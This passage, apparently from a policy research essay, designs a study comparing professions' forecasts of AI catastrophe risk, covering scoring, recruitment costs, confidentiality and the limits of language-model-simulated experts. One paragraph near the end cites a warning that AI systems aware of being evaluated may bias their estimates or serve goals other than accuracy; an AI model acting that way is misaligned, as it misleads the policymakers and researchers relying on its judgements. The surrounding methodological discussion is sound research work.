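Those comparisons could show that professions differ, but not which is more accurate. To measure accuracy, the study needs seed questions, which Cooke's method uses to weight experts, and forecasts the organisers can check within a year or two. The organisers might ask how much cybercrime loss the FBI will report for 2027, how many hospitals in a given country will lose their records system for more than a week, or how well AI will score on a difficult test by the end of 2027.

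All six groups should answer all these questions, including those outside their field. If operators beat everyone on hospital failures but do no better than others on cybercrime, they have useful knowledge of hospitals. If they beat everyone on both, they may just be good forecasters, and the organisers could look for the same skill elsewhere.

The errors could also be used to estimate ρ within each profession and between professions. If AI researchers' errors on 40 questions had an average correlation of 0.5 with each other and 0.1 with underwriters' errors, underwriters would add a lot of independent information, at least on questions like these. If both correlations were 0.5, underwriters would add almost none. One unexpected event could distort these correlations, as it can distort calibration scores, so the questions should cover subjects that don't depend on the same events.

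Finally, the organisers would calculate the pooled forecast for each question with and without underwriters, using weights chosen before the answers came in, and compare the scores. The number of questions is the main constraint, because 378 forecasts of one event can be scored against only one outcome. Even a clear improvement on 40 ordinary questions would be weak evidence that underwriters improve forecasts of catastrophe.

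### Employers and prior concern

A difference between security engineers and AI researchers might come from their employers, as some differences between toxicologists may have, so the organisers need to record whether each participant's employer sells AI, security services or insurance. They should also record each participant's country and experience with AI tools. Sixty-three engineers are too few to analyse every combination of these, but the organisers can recruit enough people from at least two kinds of employer to compare their answers.

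Prior concern about AI is harder to deal with. Underwriters who volunteer may be more worried than their colleagues, so comparing them with randomly selected AI researchers could be misleading. Inviting people at random from professional membership lists would help, as would an invitation that doesn't mention catastrophe, like the one Grace and colleagues used. The organisers could also ask people how worried they are about AI on a sign-up form several weeks before the survey, then compare those who started out equally worried.

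That adjustment could hide a real difference. If security engineers are worried because they have seen AI-assisted attacks succeed, their concern comes partly from the knowledge the study is meant to measure. Comparing them only with equally worried economists would remove some of the effect of that knowledge from the result. The organisers should publish the comparison with and without the adjustment.

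### Recruitment, cost and confidentiality

At LEAP's pay of roughly $227 an hour, 378 people working three hours each would cost about $257,000. Adding 35 people from each of four professions to LEAP, also for three hours each, would cost about $95,000. Facilitators, software and staff would be extra, and practitioners may want higher pay than academics. To get 63 participants, organisers would need to invite 420 people if 15% accept, as in the AI Impacts survey, or 900 if 7% accept, as in LEAP.

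Professional associations could supply that many actuaries, but participants in the 2026 workshop noted that people who know both a field of risk and AI are much harder to find. They also said that experts struggle to give informed judgements without data. Jackson and colleagues expect practical knowledge of AI to spread over time, so professionals who cannot answer some of the questions today may be able to in a few years.

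Workshop participants suggested superforecasters as a partial substitute, but doubted that a generalist could judge, for example, whether a particular AI ability would help an attacker with one step of an attack. Superforecasters could make such estimates after reading practitioners' written reasons, and writing these would take practitioners less time than completing a full survey. However, superforecasters could not supply facts that no practitioner had written down.

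Practitioners may also have to keep the most useful facts secret. An operator who explains why a plant would take a month to recover could show attackers where to strike, and an underwriter's loss records belong to the insurer. Workshop participants supported sharing general findings widely and reserving sensitive details for trusted technical bodies. In a survey, an operator could give the public study a probability and a broad reason, such as "shared supplier", and describe the weakness only to a small authorized group.

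Participants in the workshop also wanted legal protection for people who disclose a danger before anyone has fixed it. They cited NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System as a model, an independent channel that exists because companies hesitated to share data directly with regulators. A similar body could hold the names of surveyed operators, so that neither employers nor the researchers analysing the answers could connect an estimate to a particular plant. Publishing results for very small groups would still be risky, because colleagues could easily guess who the only two grid operators from a small country were.

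### Can simulated experts stand in?

When experts such as underwriters are scarce, a language model can quickly simulate them. Jackson and colleagues report that some simulated experts' risk estimates have correlated highly with those of real experts, and that telling a model which kind of expert to play improved its answers in one study. But a high correlation only means that the simulated and real experts rank the risks similarly, and every simulated estimate could still be far too low.

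The missing professions are probably among the hardest to simulate. Jackson and colleagues cite research that found models' estimates were biased towards subjects common in their training data. Academic papers on AI risk are public, while claims files, maintenance records and reports on private break-ins mostly are not. Models may therefore simulate AI researchers fairly realistically, but grid operators much less so. Even SaferAI's simulated security experts often gave lower estimates of the number of attackers and the damage than real experts did.

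Simulated experts also share errors. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) tested nine language models as judges on 1,000 items with known answers. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine were equivalent to only 2.18 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item on average. An organiser who asked one model to play 300 people from six professions could get a convincing range of opinions that mostly reflected that model's errors.

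Using AI to estimate the danger of AI is also circular. Jackson and colleagues warn that as AI systems become more aware that they are being evaluated, their estimates may become more biased or even serve goals other than accuracy. Policymakers may also trust simulated estimates less than human experts' estimates, even if both prove equally accurate.

Simulation could still make the human study cheaper. The organisers could use simulated participants to find confusing questions before paying people to answer them. They could also have a model predict each profession's answers before the survey, then compare the predictions with the real answers. If the predictions for underwriters were accurate on questions about recovery and losses, later surveys might need fewer underwriters for similar questions. The first survey would need the full number, because there are no underwriters' answers yet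 to check a simulation against.
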